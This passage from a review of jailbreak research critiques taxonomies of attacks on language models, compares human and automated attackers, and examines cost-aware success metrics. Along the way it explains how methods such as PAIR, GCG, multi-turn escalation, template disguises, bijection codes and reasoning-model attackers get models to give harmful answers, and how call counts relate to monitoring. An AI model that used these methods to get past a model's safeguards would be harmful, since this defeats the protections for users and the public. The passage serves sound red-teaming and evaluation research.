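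Sorting attacks by cause is difficult because it requires a theory of why the model fails, while a scheme based on construction can be checked against an attack program's code. Peláez-González and colleagues acknowledge that the reasons safeguards fail are still poorly understood. Testing its predictions would make their scheme more convincing. For example, if rare-language attacks succeed because safety training left out those languages, then adding safety training examples in them should stop these attacks and leave role-play attacks mostly unaffected.

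### Do different people assign the same labels?

A taxonomy is only reliable if two people who apply it separately reach the same answer, and there is little evidence on whether they do. Chu and colleagues report strong agreement among three annotators, with a K-alpha of 0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. GPT-4, their judge model, matched the annotators' majority vote on 94.84% of 640 responses. But both figures measure agreement on whether an attack succeeded, not on which class an attack such as AutoDAN belongs to. Giarrusso and colleagues report no agreement figure for their 1,364 labelled conversations.

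Their experiment with GPT-5 gives some indirect evidence. The researchers selected 91 successful jailbreaks, asked GPT-5 to name the techniques that would cause the model to comply, and compared its answers with the human labels. At the level of the seven families, GPT-5 found on average 22% of the labels without the taxonomy and 26% with the taxonomy in its instructions. At the next level down, the share rose from 14% to 20%. If GPT-5 were a second annotator, this would be very poor agreement.

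However, high agreement is harder to reach here than in a normal agreement test. GPT-5 was not given the model's final reply and was asked to name only the techniques that would work, while the human labels covered every technique in the conversation. It may have left out techniques that it recognised but judged ineffective. Two trained people with the same instructions would probably agree more often, but nobody knows how much more.

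The taxonomy was more useful for the simpler task of deciding whether somebody was attempting a jailbreak. Adding it to GPT-5's instructions raised the detection rate from 65.9% to 78.0%. All 91 conversations were jailbreaks, so the test doesn't measure how often the longer instructions would have raised false alarms about ordinary users.

Comparing the schemes is another rough test of agreement, and the results are not encouraging. Even specialists disagree about whether AutoDAN is a black-box attack, which should be easier to decide than whether a prompt works by persuasion or by conflicting goals.

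### One label or several

MLCommons makes the best case for giving each attack a single label. It complains that organisations test models with informal collections of attacks and then can't explain to an auditor what they covered. When every prompt has one label, the class counts add up to the total and gaps are easy to see. MLCommons can therefore state that the first full version of the benchmark includes at least one mechanism from each of the eight categories, though not all 17 mechanisms. If prompts could have several labels, a developer could claim to cover five categories with one elaborate prompt.

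Giving each conversation a single label also makes success rates easier to interpret. Giarrusso and colleagues allowed several labels per conversation, and the counts in their results add up to 2,457 for 1,364 conversations. A jailbreak that combined role-play with conflicting goals raised the success rate of both families, even if only one of them made the attack work. The choice of task also distorted the rates. One task, breaking an arbitrary rule, had a success rate of 48%, so a technique that students used often on that task would look more effective than it was.

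Single labels are a poor fit for real attacks, which combine techniques. MLCommons tells annotators to choose the dominant mechanism, but they may disagree about which one that is. LAA, for example, puts a request inside a hand-written template and then searches for a suffix. Peláez-González and colleagues assign what appears to be the same attack to all three of their causes. Putting it in one class would hide either the template or the search, and a developer who fixed only the part named by the label might find that the attack still worked.

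Hong and colleagues instead list an attack wherever one of its components fits. This preserves more information but makes comparison difficult. GCG appears under two kinds of white-box optimization, and the boundary between them is unclear because GCG uses gradients to choose a suffix. IRIS, in which a model explains its own refusal, appears once with PAIR and once with Crescendo. A count of attacks per class would depend on how thoroughly someone had looked for additional places to list each attack.

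A better solution is to answer each question separately. PAIR would then be classified as an attack that uses an attacker model to write prompts, needs only black-box access, starts without an existing jailbreak and makes each prompt a single message. GCG would share only the last two properties. Nobody would have to choose between calling PAIR feedback-based and calling it role-play. The dispute over heuristic and feedback-based attacks would become a question of whether the score selects prompts or directs the next change.

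Separate answers also have drawbacks. Annotators must do more work, and some answers depend on each other. For example, a gradient search always needs access to a model's internals. Seven families also allow 127 combinations, far too many to study with 185 successful conversations. The contest's most effective pair of techniques combined prefix injection (making the model begin its answer in a particular way) with a harmless goal set beside a harmful one. It succeeded in 6 of 20 conversations, too small a sample for a reliable rate. A benchmark could reduce this problem by reporting results for one question at a time and publishing the full records for anyone studying combinations.

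Mechanism is the only question that may require several answers, because a single message can combine a fictional setting, false authority and an odd spelling. Harm depends on the request rather than the technique. The same PAIR program can be used to seek a recipe for a weapon or an insulting joke, so a success rate for PAIR means little unless the requests are listed with it.

A taxonomy needs to record the access required to discover an attack separately from the access required to deploy it. With only one entry for access, it must label the strings that the students in Rome pasted as either white-box, which suggests that most people couldn't use them, or black-box, which doesn't show how much work someone else had to do first.

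## Human and automated attackers compared

A taxonomy can record whether a person or a program chooses each new prompt, but not how much skill the attacker needs for either method. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) expresses the usual view that attacking by hand takes skilled professionals, extensive planning and considerable time, and that automation removes these limits. Some researchers go further and claim that anyone can now jailbreak a model, but their experiments mostly measure whether an attack works, not who could carry it out.

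### Automated and manual attacks in competition logs

The largest dataset comes from Crucible, an online platform where people practise attacking AI systems. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges, made between February 2024 and March 2025. They work at Dreadnode, the company that built the platform. In a typical challenge, the user tries to make a model reveal a secret string, so success can be checked without a judge model. Many of the challenges ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo or Mixtral, both weak by current standards.

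The logs don't record who used a program, so the researchers had to infer it. They divided each user's submissions into sessions, starting a new one after any gap of more than five minutes. They labeled a session automated if it had more than 1,000 requests, or more than 40 within a minute, and manual if it had ten or fewer. They trained a classifier on these clear cases, then had Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o examine the sessions that looked automated. They identified 868 of the 19,823 sessions as automated.

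Each unit in the main comparison was a user paired with a challenge that the user tried. A pair counted as automated if it included any automated session.

| How the user attacked the challenge | Pairs | Share solved |
|---|---|---|
| By program only | 160 | 76.9% |
| By program and by hand | 187 | 63.1% |
| All automated pairs | 347 | 69.5% |
| By hand only | about 6,280 | 47.6% |

The paper says that 5.2% of users employed automation, but this figure is actually the automated share of the pairs (347 of 6,627).

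A rough check using the published rates for each challenge indicates that the automated users' lead does not come from choosing easier challenges. If the manual users had attempted the challenges in the same proportions as the automated users, and kept their own success rate on each, they would have solved about 48%, almost exactly what they did solve.

Persistence may explain much more of the difference. The number of requests was the classifier's most important feature, so a user who gave up after three messages almost always counted as manual, while one who sent hundreds was likely to count as automated. Mulla and colleagues report an average of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8.0 per manual session, but these figures fit the total number of attempts only if they are averages per pair. On that reading, the automated pairs, about 5% of the total, made three quarters of all attempts.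 They averaged about 680 attempts per challenge solved, compared with 17 for the manual pairs.

The programs may therefore have won because they made more attempts rather than better ones. However, the figure of 680 exaggerates their inefficiency, because a few very hard challenges accounted for a large share of the attempts. One of them received 55,201 attempts, and only 14 people solved it.

Differences in skill are harder to check, because the logs contain nothing about users' experience. Someone who can write a program to attack a model probably knows more about software than the average visitor, although Crucible's example code made writing one easier. Comparing each user's manual and automated attacks would help. If people who automate some challenges also do unusually well on those they attack by hand, part of the advantage comes from their skill rather than their programs. Mulla and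 colleagues do not report this comparison, though their logs should allow it.

The paper recommends combining human creativity with automated execution, but in its data, users who combined the two solved fewer challenges than those who used only a program. The data don't support the recommendation, though they don't refute it either, since many people probably turn to a program only after failing by hand.

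Successful users who worked by hand took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes for automated attacks. The paper calls this 5.2 times faster, but the ratio of the medians is 7.7. As the researchers acknowledge, few people would write a program for a challenge they can solve in two minutes, so the automated times come from harder cases. Times were measured from the first submission, so they exclude programming done beforehand but include any breaks, even overnight ones.

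### Experienced people against automated attacks

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) found the opposite ranking. They compared experienced red teamers with six automated attacks, including PAIR, GCG, AutoDAN and GPTFuzz, on 240 HarmBench requests. The targets were four versions of Llama 3 8B, each with a different defence. Up to three people could try each request. Each person had at most 30 minutes and could not see the others' work.

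On the three defences with public code, the human ASR was between 19.6 and 65.4 percentage points higher than the combined ASR of all six programs. On the fourth, CYGNET, people succeeded on 70.4% of requests. CYGNET's developers had reported 0% for automated attacks, but under different test conditions. The average successful attack took between 12.6 and 17.3 minutes, depending on the defence.

The comparison was uneven because every automated attack had to work in a single message, while the human attackers could hold a conversation. Of the humans' successful HarmBench jailbreaks, 91.62% took more than one turn. The humans could also adjust how random the model's replies were. Two of the automated attacks, however, had the advantage of white-box access. Li and colleagues warn against treating the results as a one-to-one comparison, and note that human red teaming costs orders of magnitude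 more.

A fairer comparison would use an automated attacker that can also hold a conversation. Crescendo would have qualified, but its code was not yet available. The J2 attackers described earlier qualify, and Panfilov and colleagues cite them as evidence that the most capable model attackers now perform as well as experienced human red teamers. If so, much of the gap in 2024 probably came from the single-message limit rather than from any ability unique to people. But J2 depends on an experienced red teamer's opening conversation, so the result does not show that human expertise is unnecessary.

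Li and colleagues' study shows little about beginners, because most of the participants had tested at least three frontier models before release. It does suggest that skill at attacking models is not enough for some subjects. In a separate experiment, the red teamers tried to recover biological knowledge from a model that its developers had retrained to forget it. None of them had technical experience in biosecurity, and they found it hard to succeed within 30 minutes. Li and colleagues removed the time limit and ended the experiment after a total of 240 hours of work. The red teamers' ASR was still 25.6 percentage points higher than that of the six programs combined, but it was lower than their ASR on any of the HarmBench defences. Li and colleagues suspect that attackers may need knowledge of the subject to extract highly technical answers.

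People and programs also find different weaknesses. Panfilov and colleagues note that human testers often miss the unnatural strings that gradient searches discover, while automated methods don't naturally produce some techniques that people have invented, such as spreading an attack over several turns. Such a technique often works on other models too, and a program can apply it with little effort once someone has found it.

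### The gap between attacker and target

Whether people keep up with programs also depends on the target. Panfilov and colleagues used scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, to measure the general capability of attackers and targets. If the attacker's score is a and the target's is t, both written as fractions, the capability gap is

δ = ln(a / (1 − a)) − ln(t / (1 − t))

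The gap is zero when the scores are equal and positive when the attacker's is higher. For each pair of models, the researchers took the highest ASR from four attacks, with up to 25 attempts per request, and fitted a curve for each target. The median curve is

ASR = 1 / (1 + exp(0.79 − 1.73δ))

An attacker with the same score as its target would therefore succeed on about 31% of requests.

To forecast how well people will do, Panfilov and colleagues assumed a human red teamer would score 89.8%. The curve then predicts an ASR of about 64% against a target that scores 80%, and 11% against one that scores 95%. No people took part, so the forecast describes a hypothetical person who attacks as the four programs do. The researchers acknowledge that real red teamers learn as they work and carry tricks from one request to the next. Red teamers can also use a better attacker model when one becomes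 available, so their capability isn't fixed.

In this formula, the predicted ASR depends only on the gap between attacker and target, so it does not change if both improve and the gap stays constant. A model deployed without updates becomes easier to attack each time someone releases a more capable open model, even if attackers learn nothing new about jailbreaking. A person working without such tools would gradually fall behind the newest targets.

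General capability only roughly predicts how well either side does. Four early Llama models resisted attack much better than their scores predicted, probably because of their safety training. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a review since updated, reports that attackers with only a billion parameters have jailbroken much larger models after specialised training. Panfilov and colleagues foresaw this possibility, though they note that attackers trained against one target often do poorly against newer ones. The forecast for people is also fragile because small differences in score have a large effect near the top of the scale, so a few faulty test questions could change it considerably.

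Attackers' success was more closely related to their scores in the social sciences, including psychology, than in science and engineering. This is only a correlation, but it suggests persuasiveness may matter as much as technical knowledge. Researchers who measure only participants' programming experience could therefore misjudge who is a skilled attacker.

### Reasoning models and the non-expert

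Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) write in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, make jailbreaking inexpensive and "accessible to non-experts". They instructed four of these models (DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B) to jailbreak nine target models in ten-turn conversations. Nobody intervened after a conversation began.

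The experiment used 70 harmful requests. Three judge models scored each reply from 0 to 5, with 5 reserved for detailed instructions that a layperson could follow. To check the judges, the researchers scored 100 replies themselves, and the two sets of scores agreed closely.

The headline success rate, 97.14%, is the share of requests (68 of 70) for which at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target produced a reply with the top score. If each pairing had an independent 10% chance of producing such a reply to each request, about 98% of requests would count as successes. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* repeats the 97.14% without mentioning that it pools results from all 36 pairings.

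The rates for single targets are more informative, though each still pools four attackers. They ranged from 2.86% for Claude 4 Sonnet to 90% for DeepSeek-V3, with GPT-4o at 61.43%. Among the attackers, DeepSeek-R1 obtained a top score from at least one target on 90% of requests, but Qwen3 235B did so on only 12.86%. Qwen3 235B often disclosed its own tactics or tried to prevent the jailbreak it was supposed to carry out.

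Two control experiments support the claim that the attackers made a difference. When Hagendorff and colleagues put the requests directly to the targets, the highest rate of top scores was 4.28%. When they used DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model, as the attacker on ten requests, only four of 900 replies received the top score. They conclude that reasoning ability is essential. However, one non-reasoning attacker is weak evidence for that, and Qwen3 235B's results show that reasoning ability isn't sufficient.

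The study included no human attackers, expert or non-expert. The researchers infer that jailbreaking has become accessible from how little help the attacking models needed once they had their instructions. But writing those instructions took expertise. An attacker given only a brief order to jailbreak the target did not appear able to succeed. The full instructions explained how to conduct the conversation, how to handle refusals and which persuasive strategies to try, and the researchers had refined them through extensive pretesting. The attackers mostly used the suggested strategies.

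Hagendorff and colleagues withhold the instructions for security reasons, but this would give little protection if a beginner could easily write an equivalent set. Their experiment is good evidence that a person with such instructions can leave the conversation to a model, but it provides no evidence about how long a beginner would need to write them.

The researchers also tested a simple defence, a fixed safety instruction added to every message that reached the target. With DeepSeek-R1 as the attacker and ten of the requests, only five of 900 prompts led to a jailbreak. An experienced attacker would probably revise the attacker model's instructions and try again. A beginner might not know what to change, and the experiment did not test whether the model could work that out on its own.

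Non-experts also have difficulty telling whether an answer is correct. Hagendorff and colleagues checked some replies by hand but could not confirm the accuracy of all of them. A detailed answer can get the top score from a judge model and still contain mistakes that only a specialist would notice.

### "Anyone with a keyboard"

In 2025 the security company HiddenLayer announced a prompt technique called Policy Puppetry, which it described as a "point-and-shoot approach" that works against any model. The company wrote that "anyone with a keyboard" could now ask for instructions such as how to enrich uranium. SecurityWeek reports that HiddenLayer demonstrated the technique on models from eight developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

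The claim is about the effort needed to use the technique, and it may well be right for someone who has a finished prompt that still works. HiddenLayer's own specialists developed the technique, so the announcement is evidence of what a professional team can discover, not of what anyone could. Once developers block the published prompt, the original team can start looking for a replacement, but a person who only knows how to paste prompts must wait for someone else to find one.

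The attacks' ease of use is also less certain than the slogan suggests. According to SecurityWeek, some models required minor adjustments to the prompt, and HiddenLayer says that these attacks are extremely effective "when handcrafted" against a particular application's instructions. Beginners may be unable to make adjustments that seem minor to a specialist, and the reports describe successful tests by HiddenLayer, not by inexperienced users. HiddenLayer also has a commercial interest in the result because it sells protection for AI systems. Futurism's *Enriching Uranium With Dr. Cuddy* quotes the company's conclusion that "additional security tools and detection methods are needed".

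### Designing a test of attackers' skill

To find out whether automation removes the need for skill, researchers would have to recruit beginners and experts and randomly assign members of each group to attack by hand or with a program. If beginners with the program did about as well as experts with it, and much better than beginners without it, the program would have replaced most of the skill. If the program helped both groups but experts still did far better, skill would still matter. Random assignment would remove the main weakness of the Crucible data, which is that users chose whether to automate.

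The researchers would need to measure skill before the test instead of relying on job titles. They could give everyone the same practice target and record how many tasks each person completed by hand. Measuring programming, persuasive writing and subject knowledge separately would show which of these matters. They would also need to recruit carefully, because prize contests, such as the one Nasr and colleagues ran, attract people who already expect to do well, and the expert hours logged in bounty programmes provide little evidence about beginners.

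Every participant should face the same versions of the same targets, with the same filters, for the same length of time. Li and colleagues' limit of 30 minutes would be a reasonable start, perhaps with a longer session for technical subjects. The time limit should cover installing the program, finding an attacker model that won't refuse, and fixing errors, because a beginner may get stuck on these steps. The results should include everyone who runs out of time.

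The beginners who work by hand would be the main control group. As a second control, researchers should resend the plain request as many times as the program calls the target, to measure how much repetition alone achieves. They could also separate finding a jailbreak from using one by giving some beginners a finished jailbreak, others a general attack program with its instructions, and the rest only the name of the target. Participants may look for published jailbreaks online, so the researchers should either prevent this or record it as part of the method.

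Participants and researchers also need to agree on what counts as success. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) points out that current red teaming has no standard definition of success. Secret strings like Crucible's are practical targets because they are harmless and there is no dispute about whether an attacker has found one. However, someone who can extract a password may not be able to get useful chemistry instructions. The test should also include some harmful requests, with judges who don't know which group produced each answer.

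Such a study would need about 75 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference like the one in the Crucible data (47.6% success by hand and 69.5% with a program) at the usual 5% significance level. This assumes that each person attempts one task. Finding out whether the program helps beginners more than experts is harder, because it means comparing two differences. Detecting an extra benefit of 22 percentage points for beginners would take about 150 people in each of four groups, or 600 in all. Giving each person several tasks would reduce these numbers, but less than proportionally, because one person's results tend to be similar across tasks.

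The answer would apply only to the models and programs tested. A program that beginners can use successfully against one model may fail against its successor, then work again a month later with a better attacker model. Researchers could repeat the study with new targets and attacker models but keep the original practice target, to distinguish changes in the technology from changes in the volunteers.

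## Counting queries and compute: the cost-aware success rate

The ordinary ASR counts an attack that succeeds with its first message the same as one that succeeds only after hundreds. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Menon and Cheng (2026) propose subtracting a small penalty from each success for the calls it needed. They argue that every call to a deployed system gives its operator another chance to notice the attack and intervene, so a long attack is riskier than a short one even for an attacker with plenty of computing power.

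### How the score works

Suppose an attack succeeds after K calls to the target beyond the first, and the evaluator has set N as the most extra calls it may make. The success then scores

1 − c(K/N)²

where c sets the size of the penalty. A failure scores 0. Menon and Cheng use c = 0.2, average the scores over all requests and recommend publishing the result, the cost-aware ASR, next to the ordinary one. For an attack that makes a single call, K is 0 and the two figures are equal.

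The paper tested the measure on 100 requests from JailbreakBench, a public set of harmful requests. Each attack ran once per request against three open models with about seven billion parameters each. GCG had a budget of 250 steps and PAIR had 20. The third attack, PAP, rewords each request persuasively and sends it once. The last column of the table, which is not from the paper, divides an attack's total steps by its number of successes. This calculation relies on the paper's statement that GCG and PAIR used their whole budgets.

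| Target | Attack | ASR | Cost-aware ASR | Steps per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | GCG | 54.0% | 45.3% | 463 |
| Vicuna | PAIR | 17.0% | 13.6% | 118 |
| Vicuna | PAP | 16.2% | 16.2% | 6.2 |
| Mistral | GCG | 46.0% | 39.0% | 543 |
| Mistral | PAIR | 31.0% | 24.8% | 65 |
| Mistral | PAP | 25.0% | 25.0% | 4.0 |
| Zephyr | GCG | 53.0% | 45.1% | 472 |
| Zephyr | PAIR | 60.0% | 48.0% | 33 |
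| Zephyr | PAP | 60.8% | 60.8% | 1.6 |

GCG took more than 130 times as many steps per success as PAP on Mistral, but it still leads by 14 percentage points after the discount. With c = 0.2, every success scores at least 0.8, so an attack keeps at least four fifths of its ASR however long it runs. GCG would fall to PAP's level on Mistral only if c were about 0.6. Menon and Cheng do not base 0.2 on an estimate of how often monitoring catches attackers, and they leave testing particular detection systems to later work.

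The score also excludes calls made on failed requests. On Vicuna, PAIR failed on 83 of the 100 requests, and those failures used 1,660 of its 2,000 calls. A monitor could have caught the attacker during any of those 1,660 calls.

### A share of the budget

Because the formula divides K by N, the penalty for the same number of calls depends on N. Ten extra calls give a success a score of 0.95 when N is 20, but about 0.9997 when N is 250. The score therefore measures how much of the evaluator's chosen budget the attack used. Doubling N cuts the penalty for the same run to a quarter.

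This fits poorly with the argument about detection. Suppose a success on the last permitted call scores 0.8 because a monitor would have caught 20% of such attacks by then. If every extra call has the same chance of detection, that chance must be about 1.1% when N is 20 and 0.09% when N is 250. Under the formula, one call by PAIR is then 12 times as likely to be detected as one step of GCG, only because the researchers gave PAIR a smaller budget. With N = 250 for every attack, PAIR's score on Zephyr would be 59.9% instead of 48.0%, even if all its successes had needed 20 extra calls.

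The squared term is also hard to reconcile with a constant chance of detection per call. With N = 20, the first extra call lowers the score by 0.0005 and the twentieth by 0.0195. If the chance were constant, early calls would lower the score slightly more than late ones. The curve fits a monitor that flags an attack only after many odd messages. Some monitors may work that way, but the paper does not test one.

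The argument hardly applies to GCG, because the search runs on the attacker's own copy of a model, where no provider is watching. GCG's steps still require significant computing from the attacker.

### What PAIR's scores say about the runs

In all three PAIR rows, the cost-aware ASR is exactly 0.8 times the ordinary ASR. The formula gives this result only if every success used the full budget. PAIR had 108 successes across the three models, and they are very unlikely to have all come on the last permitted call, because most successes in the original PAIR experiments came early.

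The paper defines an attack as ending as soon as it succeeds or reaches its budget, but reports in its discussion that PAIR used all 20 iterations. Perhaps the program kept running after a success and recorded the budget as K. Or perhaps the judge inside PAIR's loop never detected a success, so every run continued to the end, and the separate final judge found the jailbreaks later. Either way, the scores don't show how many calls PAIR needed. If the final judge saw only the last reply of each run, it may also have missed earlier successes, which would make PAIR's ordinary ASR too low as well.

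The counting also has a smaller discrepancy. A run of 20 calls has only 19 extra calls after the first, so with N = 20 a success on the last call should score about 0.82. To get exactly 0.8, the researchers must have set N to 19 or counted the first call as extra.

Menon and Cheng suggest that PAIR's discount is larger because of a higher cost per iteration, but the formula has no term for that cost. They also report that PAIR's discount varies more than GCG's, from 3.4 to 12 percentage points. Those figures are 20% of PAIR's ordinary ASRs of 17% and 60%, so the variation comes entirely from the ordinary ASR.

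The discount changes the ranking on Vicuna and Mistral, where PAIR is ahead of PAP before it and behind afterwards. If each of PAIR's successes on Mistral had needed two extra calls, PAIR would have scored 30.9% and kept its lead. On Zephyr, even the undiscounted order depends on which requests are counted. Menon and Cheng left out requests for which PAP failed to produce a rewording, and PAP's 60.8% matches 59 successes in 97 requests. With the missing three counted as failures, PAP would have 59% and PAIR 60%.

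GCG's scores do vary, because K for GCG is the step that produced the string with the lowest loss. Menon and Cheng's table suggests that this string tended to appear late in the search. On Vicuna, the average success lost 0.16 of a possible 0.2, so the average of (K/N)² was about 0.80. On Mistral and Zephyr it was about 0.76 and 0.75. The successful strings must therefore have appeared, on average, between 75% and 90% of the way through the 250 steps, although Menon and Cheng write that the lowest-loss string often appears early. Stopping the count at that string also understates the compute used, since GCG ran all 250 steps and an attacker cannot know that no better string will follow.

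### Counting arithmetic operations

A step of GCG and a step of PAIR require very different amounts of computing. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) compares them by counting floating-point operations (FLOPs), the additions and multiplications that a computer performs. The paper borrows the idea from computer security, where a system's "work factor" is the computing effort needed to break it.

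A model with N parameters performs roughly 2NL operations to process L tokens. (This N is unrelated to the N in Menon and Cheng's formula.) Computing a gradient takes about 4NL more. Ehghaghi and colleagues add up the operations for the target, the attacker model and the judge. JailBroken, a template attack that disguises the request with a randomly chosen template, needs one reply from the target and one verdict from the judge per step. PAIR also needs a call to the attacker model. GCG needs a gradient and 128 trial evaluations per step, which together take as much computing as about 131 passes over a text of roughly 100 tokens. With a typical reply of 250 tokens, one step of GCG uses about 50 times as much of the target's computing as one step of JailBroken.

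The paper's main measure, compute to 50% risk, is the average number of operations used per request by the time an attack has succeeded on at least half of the requests. If the attack never reaches half, the measure is infinite. The table gives results on 200 HarmBench requests for the smallest and largest of three Qwen2.5 models, in trillions of operations (TFLOPs).

| Attack | Compute to 50% risk, 0.5B model | Compute to 50% risk, 7B model | ASR after ten steps, 7B model |
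|---|---|---|---|
| JailBroken | 8.2 | 22.8 | 94% |
| PAIR | 15.5 | 38.9 | 97% |
| GCG | 20.0 | 399.7 | 73% |

On the 7B model, PAIR has the highest success rate, but JailBroken reaches a 50% success rate with about 40% less compute. On the larger model, GCG needs 20 times as much compute as it does on the 7B model, while JailBroken needs only 2.8 times as much. An attacker who can choose between methods would use JailBroken's template, so the increase for GCG gives the model's developer little protection.

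Safety training also affected attacks unevenly. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version given further safety training. The training raised the compute PAIR needed to reach 50% risk from 31.3 to 44.8 TFLOPs, and JailBroken's from 21.2 to 24.5. But GCG, which never reached 50% on the original model, reached it on the safety-trained version after 189 TFLOPs. The researchers think the training covered attacks written in ordinary language but not the unnatural strings that GCG finds. On the safety-trained model, the compute JailBroken needed also varied about fivefold between kinds of harm, with harassment requiring the most and cybercrime the least.

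A second measure, average efficiency, is meant to show an attacker's success per operation. The printed formula gives an average success rate, so the published figures, which are per TFLOP, must involve a further division by compute. The measure can also give weak attacks high scores. When the researchers developed GCG strings on a 0.5B model and tried them on Qwen3-8B, the ASR was only 15%, and more steps did not help. Yet the efficiency was 4.9, compared with 1.3 for GCG run directly on Qwen2.5-7B, where the ASR was 73%. The comparison is rough because the targets differ, but someone who wants a particular answer would have little reason to choose the attack with the lower ASR.

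The absolute figures need checking, because JailBroken's reported total compute to 50% risk on the smallest model is less than a single verdict from the judge should take. The total is 8.2 TFLOPs. The judge has eight billion parameters and processes about 1,800 to 2,200 tokens per verdict, which takes at least 29 TFLOPs by the paper's formula. The average may include requests that the model answered before the attack began, counted as zero compute, though the published definition does not provide for this. If the stated lengths are right, judging also takes far more compute than running a small target model. An attacker who can recognise a useful answer by reading it would not need that extra compute.

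All the attacks had at most ten steps, so "infinite" only means that ten steps were not enough. GCG is usually allowed 500. FLOPs also leave out human work, so JailBroken's total is low partly because people wrote its disguises beforehand. Outsiders cannot calculate the FLOPs for a closed commercial model, because the company does not publish the number of parameters.

### Tokens and time

An attacker who uses a closed model can at least count tokens, which are usually what the provider charges for. Counting tokens also helps where "one call" is ambiguous. *ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack that sends the target an invented conversation of several turns as a single input, which the paper counts as one query. Crescendo waits for a real reply after each message, so it uses a query for every turn. Counting calls makes the invented conversation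 look several times more efficient, while counting tokens would show how much text the target had to process in each case.

Security Cube, which Xu, Hu and colleagues present in *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), assesses attacks on seven measures, defences on three and judges on four. According to Menon and Cheng, these include the token and time overhead of an attack. Xu and colleagues applied the framework to 13 attacks, five defences and four judges, and concluded that there are trade-offs between capability, safety and robustness. Separate measures have an advantage over a single discounted score because readers can look at tokens if they care about money, or at time if they care about speed.

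Time is the hardest of these to reproduce, because the same attack finishes sooner on a faster chip or when the provider's servers are less busy. Ehghaghi and colleagues chose FLOPs for this reason. But time still matters to an attacker who wants a result quickly, and FLOPs don't show whether a search can run in parallel or has to wait for each reply.

### Spread across configurations

Everything so far concerns the cost of one run with one set of options. Researchers usually try several sets and publish the best, and the cost of the others disappears. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose two figures to accompany the best ASR. The first, the Variant Sensitivity Measure, is

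(best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR

It is 0 if all configurations do equally well and approaches 1 if only one works. The second, Union Coverage, is the share of requests on which at least one configuration succeeded.

They ran PAIR on 100 HarmBench requests in nine configurations, combining each of its three sets of instructions with one, two or three rounds. On Mistral-7B, the best configuration had an ASR of 69%, while the mean across configurations was 39.7%. The sensitivity was 0.425 and Union Coverage was 88%. On the small Qwen3-0.6B, the best ASR was 75%, the mean was 51.6% and Union Coverage was 93%. Reporting only the 69% would overstate the success rate that someone could expect from PAIR without knowing which configuration to choose.

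However, the sensitivity figure depends on which configurations go into the mean, just as Menon and Cheng's score depends on N. Runs with one or two rounds had smaller budgets, so they did worse. Among the three configurations with three rounds, the mean on Mistral was 59% and the sensitivity only 0.145. Most of the 0.425 therefore reflects the number of rounds rather than the choice of instructions.

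Repeated attempts could explain the gap between the best ASR and Union Coverage just as well as Maple and colleagues' explanation, which is that the three sets of instructions work on different requests. With one round on Mistral, the three sets succeeded on 19%, 17% and 24% of requests. If their successes were independent, at least one set would succeed on 49% of requests, and the measured coverage was 48%. With three rounds, the predicted coverage is 93% and the measured coverage was 88%. If the sets worked on different requests, coverage should have been higher than predicted. To test their claim, the researchers could run the best set three times and count the requests it succeeds on at least once. Union Coverage is still useful to a defender who wants to know which requests are exposed, but it describes an attacker who runs every configuration.

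Their other test used bijection learning, an attack that teaches the target a made-up code through examples and then asks the question in that code. On Mistral-7B, the best of 36 configurations had an ASR of 81%, the mean was 15.9%, and every request succeeded under at least one configuration. The 81% figure therefore overstates average performance by a factor of five. But the best configuration leaves all 26 letters unchanged, so by the paper's own definition it encodes nothing. The six configurations that changed no letters averaged 66%, and the 30 that did use a code averaged 6%. Much of the attack's apparent success on Mistral may come from requests that the model would have answered in plain English. A control with unaltered requests would have measured how many there were.

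### Two cost tables and their rankings

Attacks can rank differently depending on which calls are counted. *JailbreakSkill* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists calls to the target, the attacker model, the judge and any safety filter separately, so the effect is easy to check. The paper tested each method on eight targets and two sets of requests, with at most ten target calls per request. The figures below combine its two cost tables and are averages per request, including failures.

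| Method | Target calls | Attacker, judge and filter calls | All calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakSkill | 4.4 | 7.1 | 11.5 |
| ReNeLLM | 6.1 | 57.1 | 63.2 |
| TAP | 6.2 | 44.8 | 50.9 |
| PAIR | 7.7 | 14.8 | 22.5 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 8.2 | 25.7 | 33.9 |

ReNeLLM ranks second and PAIR fourth by target calls, but counting all calls moves PAIR up to second and ReNeLLM down to last. TAP makes fewer target calls than PAIR but more than twice as many calls in total when its discarded variants are counted.

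Adding the columns treats a call to a small attacker model as equal to a call to a large target, which is rarely accurate. Let w be the average cost of a supporting call divided by the cost of a target call. Measured in target calls, PAIR then costs 7.7 + 14.8w per request and TAP costs 6.2 + 44.8w, so TAP is cheaper only if w is below about 0.05. That is possible when the attacker model runs on the attacker's own computer, but less likely when the judge is a commercial model, as GPT-4o was here. An attacker who mainly fears suspension would count only the target calls in the first column.

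JailbreakSkill ranks first on both measures, but the table leaves out the work of building its library of rewriting methods. In a later stage, the program analysed its failures and wrote new methods. Wen and colleagues put this work at less than half a call per request. The figure is small because they spread the calls over hundreds of requests, which someone who wanted only one answer could not do.

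In *Break Me If You Can*, Kulshreshtha, Su and colleagues (2026) report that their attack, SLIP, needs an average of 7.9 calls per success, the fewest of any method they tested. Crescendo was next with 8.8, followed by X-Teaming with 9.5. The count for SLIP includes calls that repair badly formatted output but excludes calls to the judge, although SLIP needs a judge to determine when to stop. According to an appendix, the full count is about 41 calls with one judge and about 104 with the three the researchers used.

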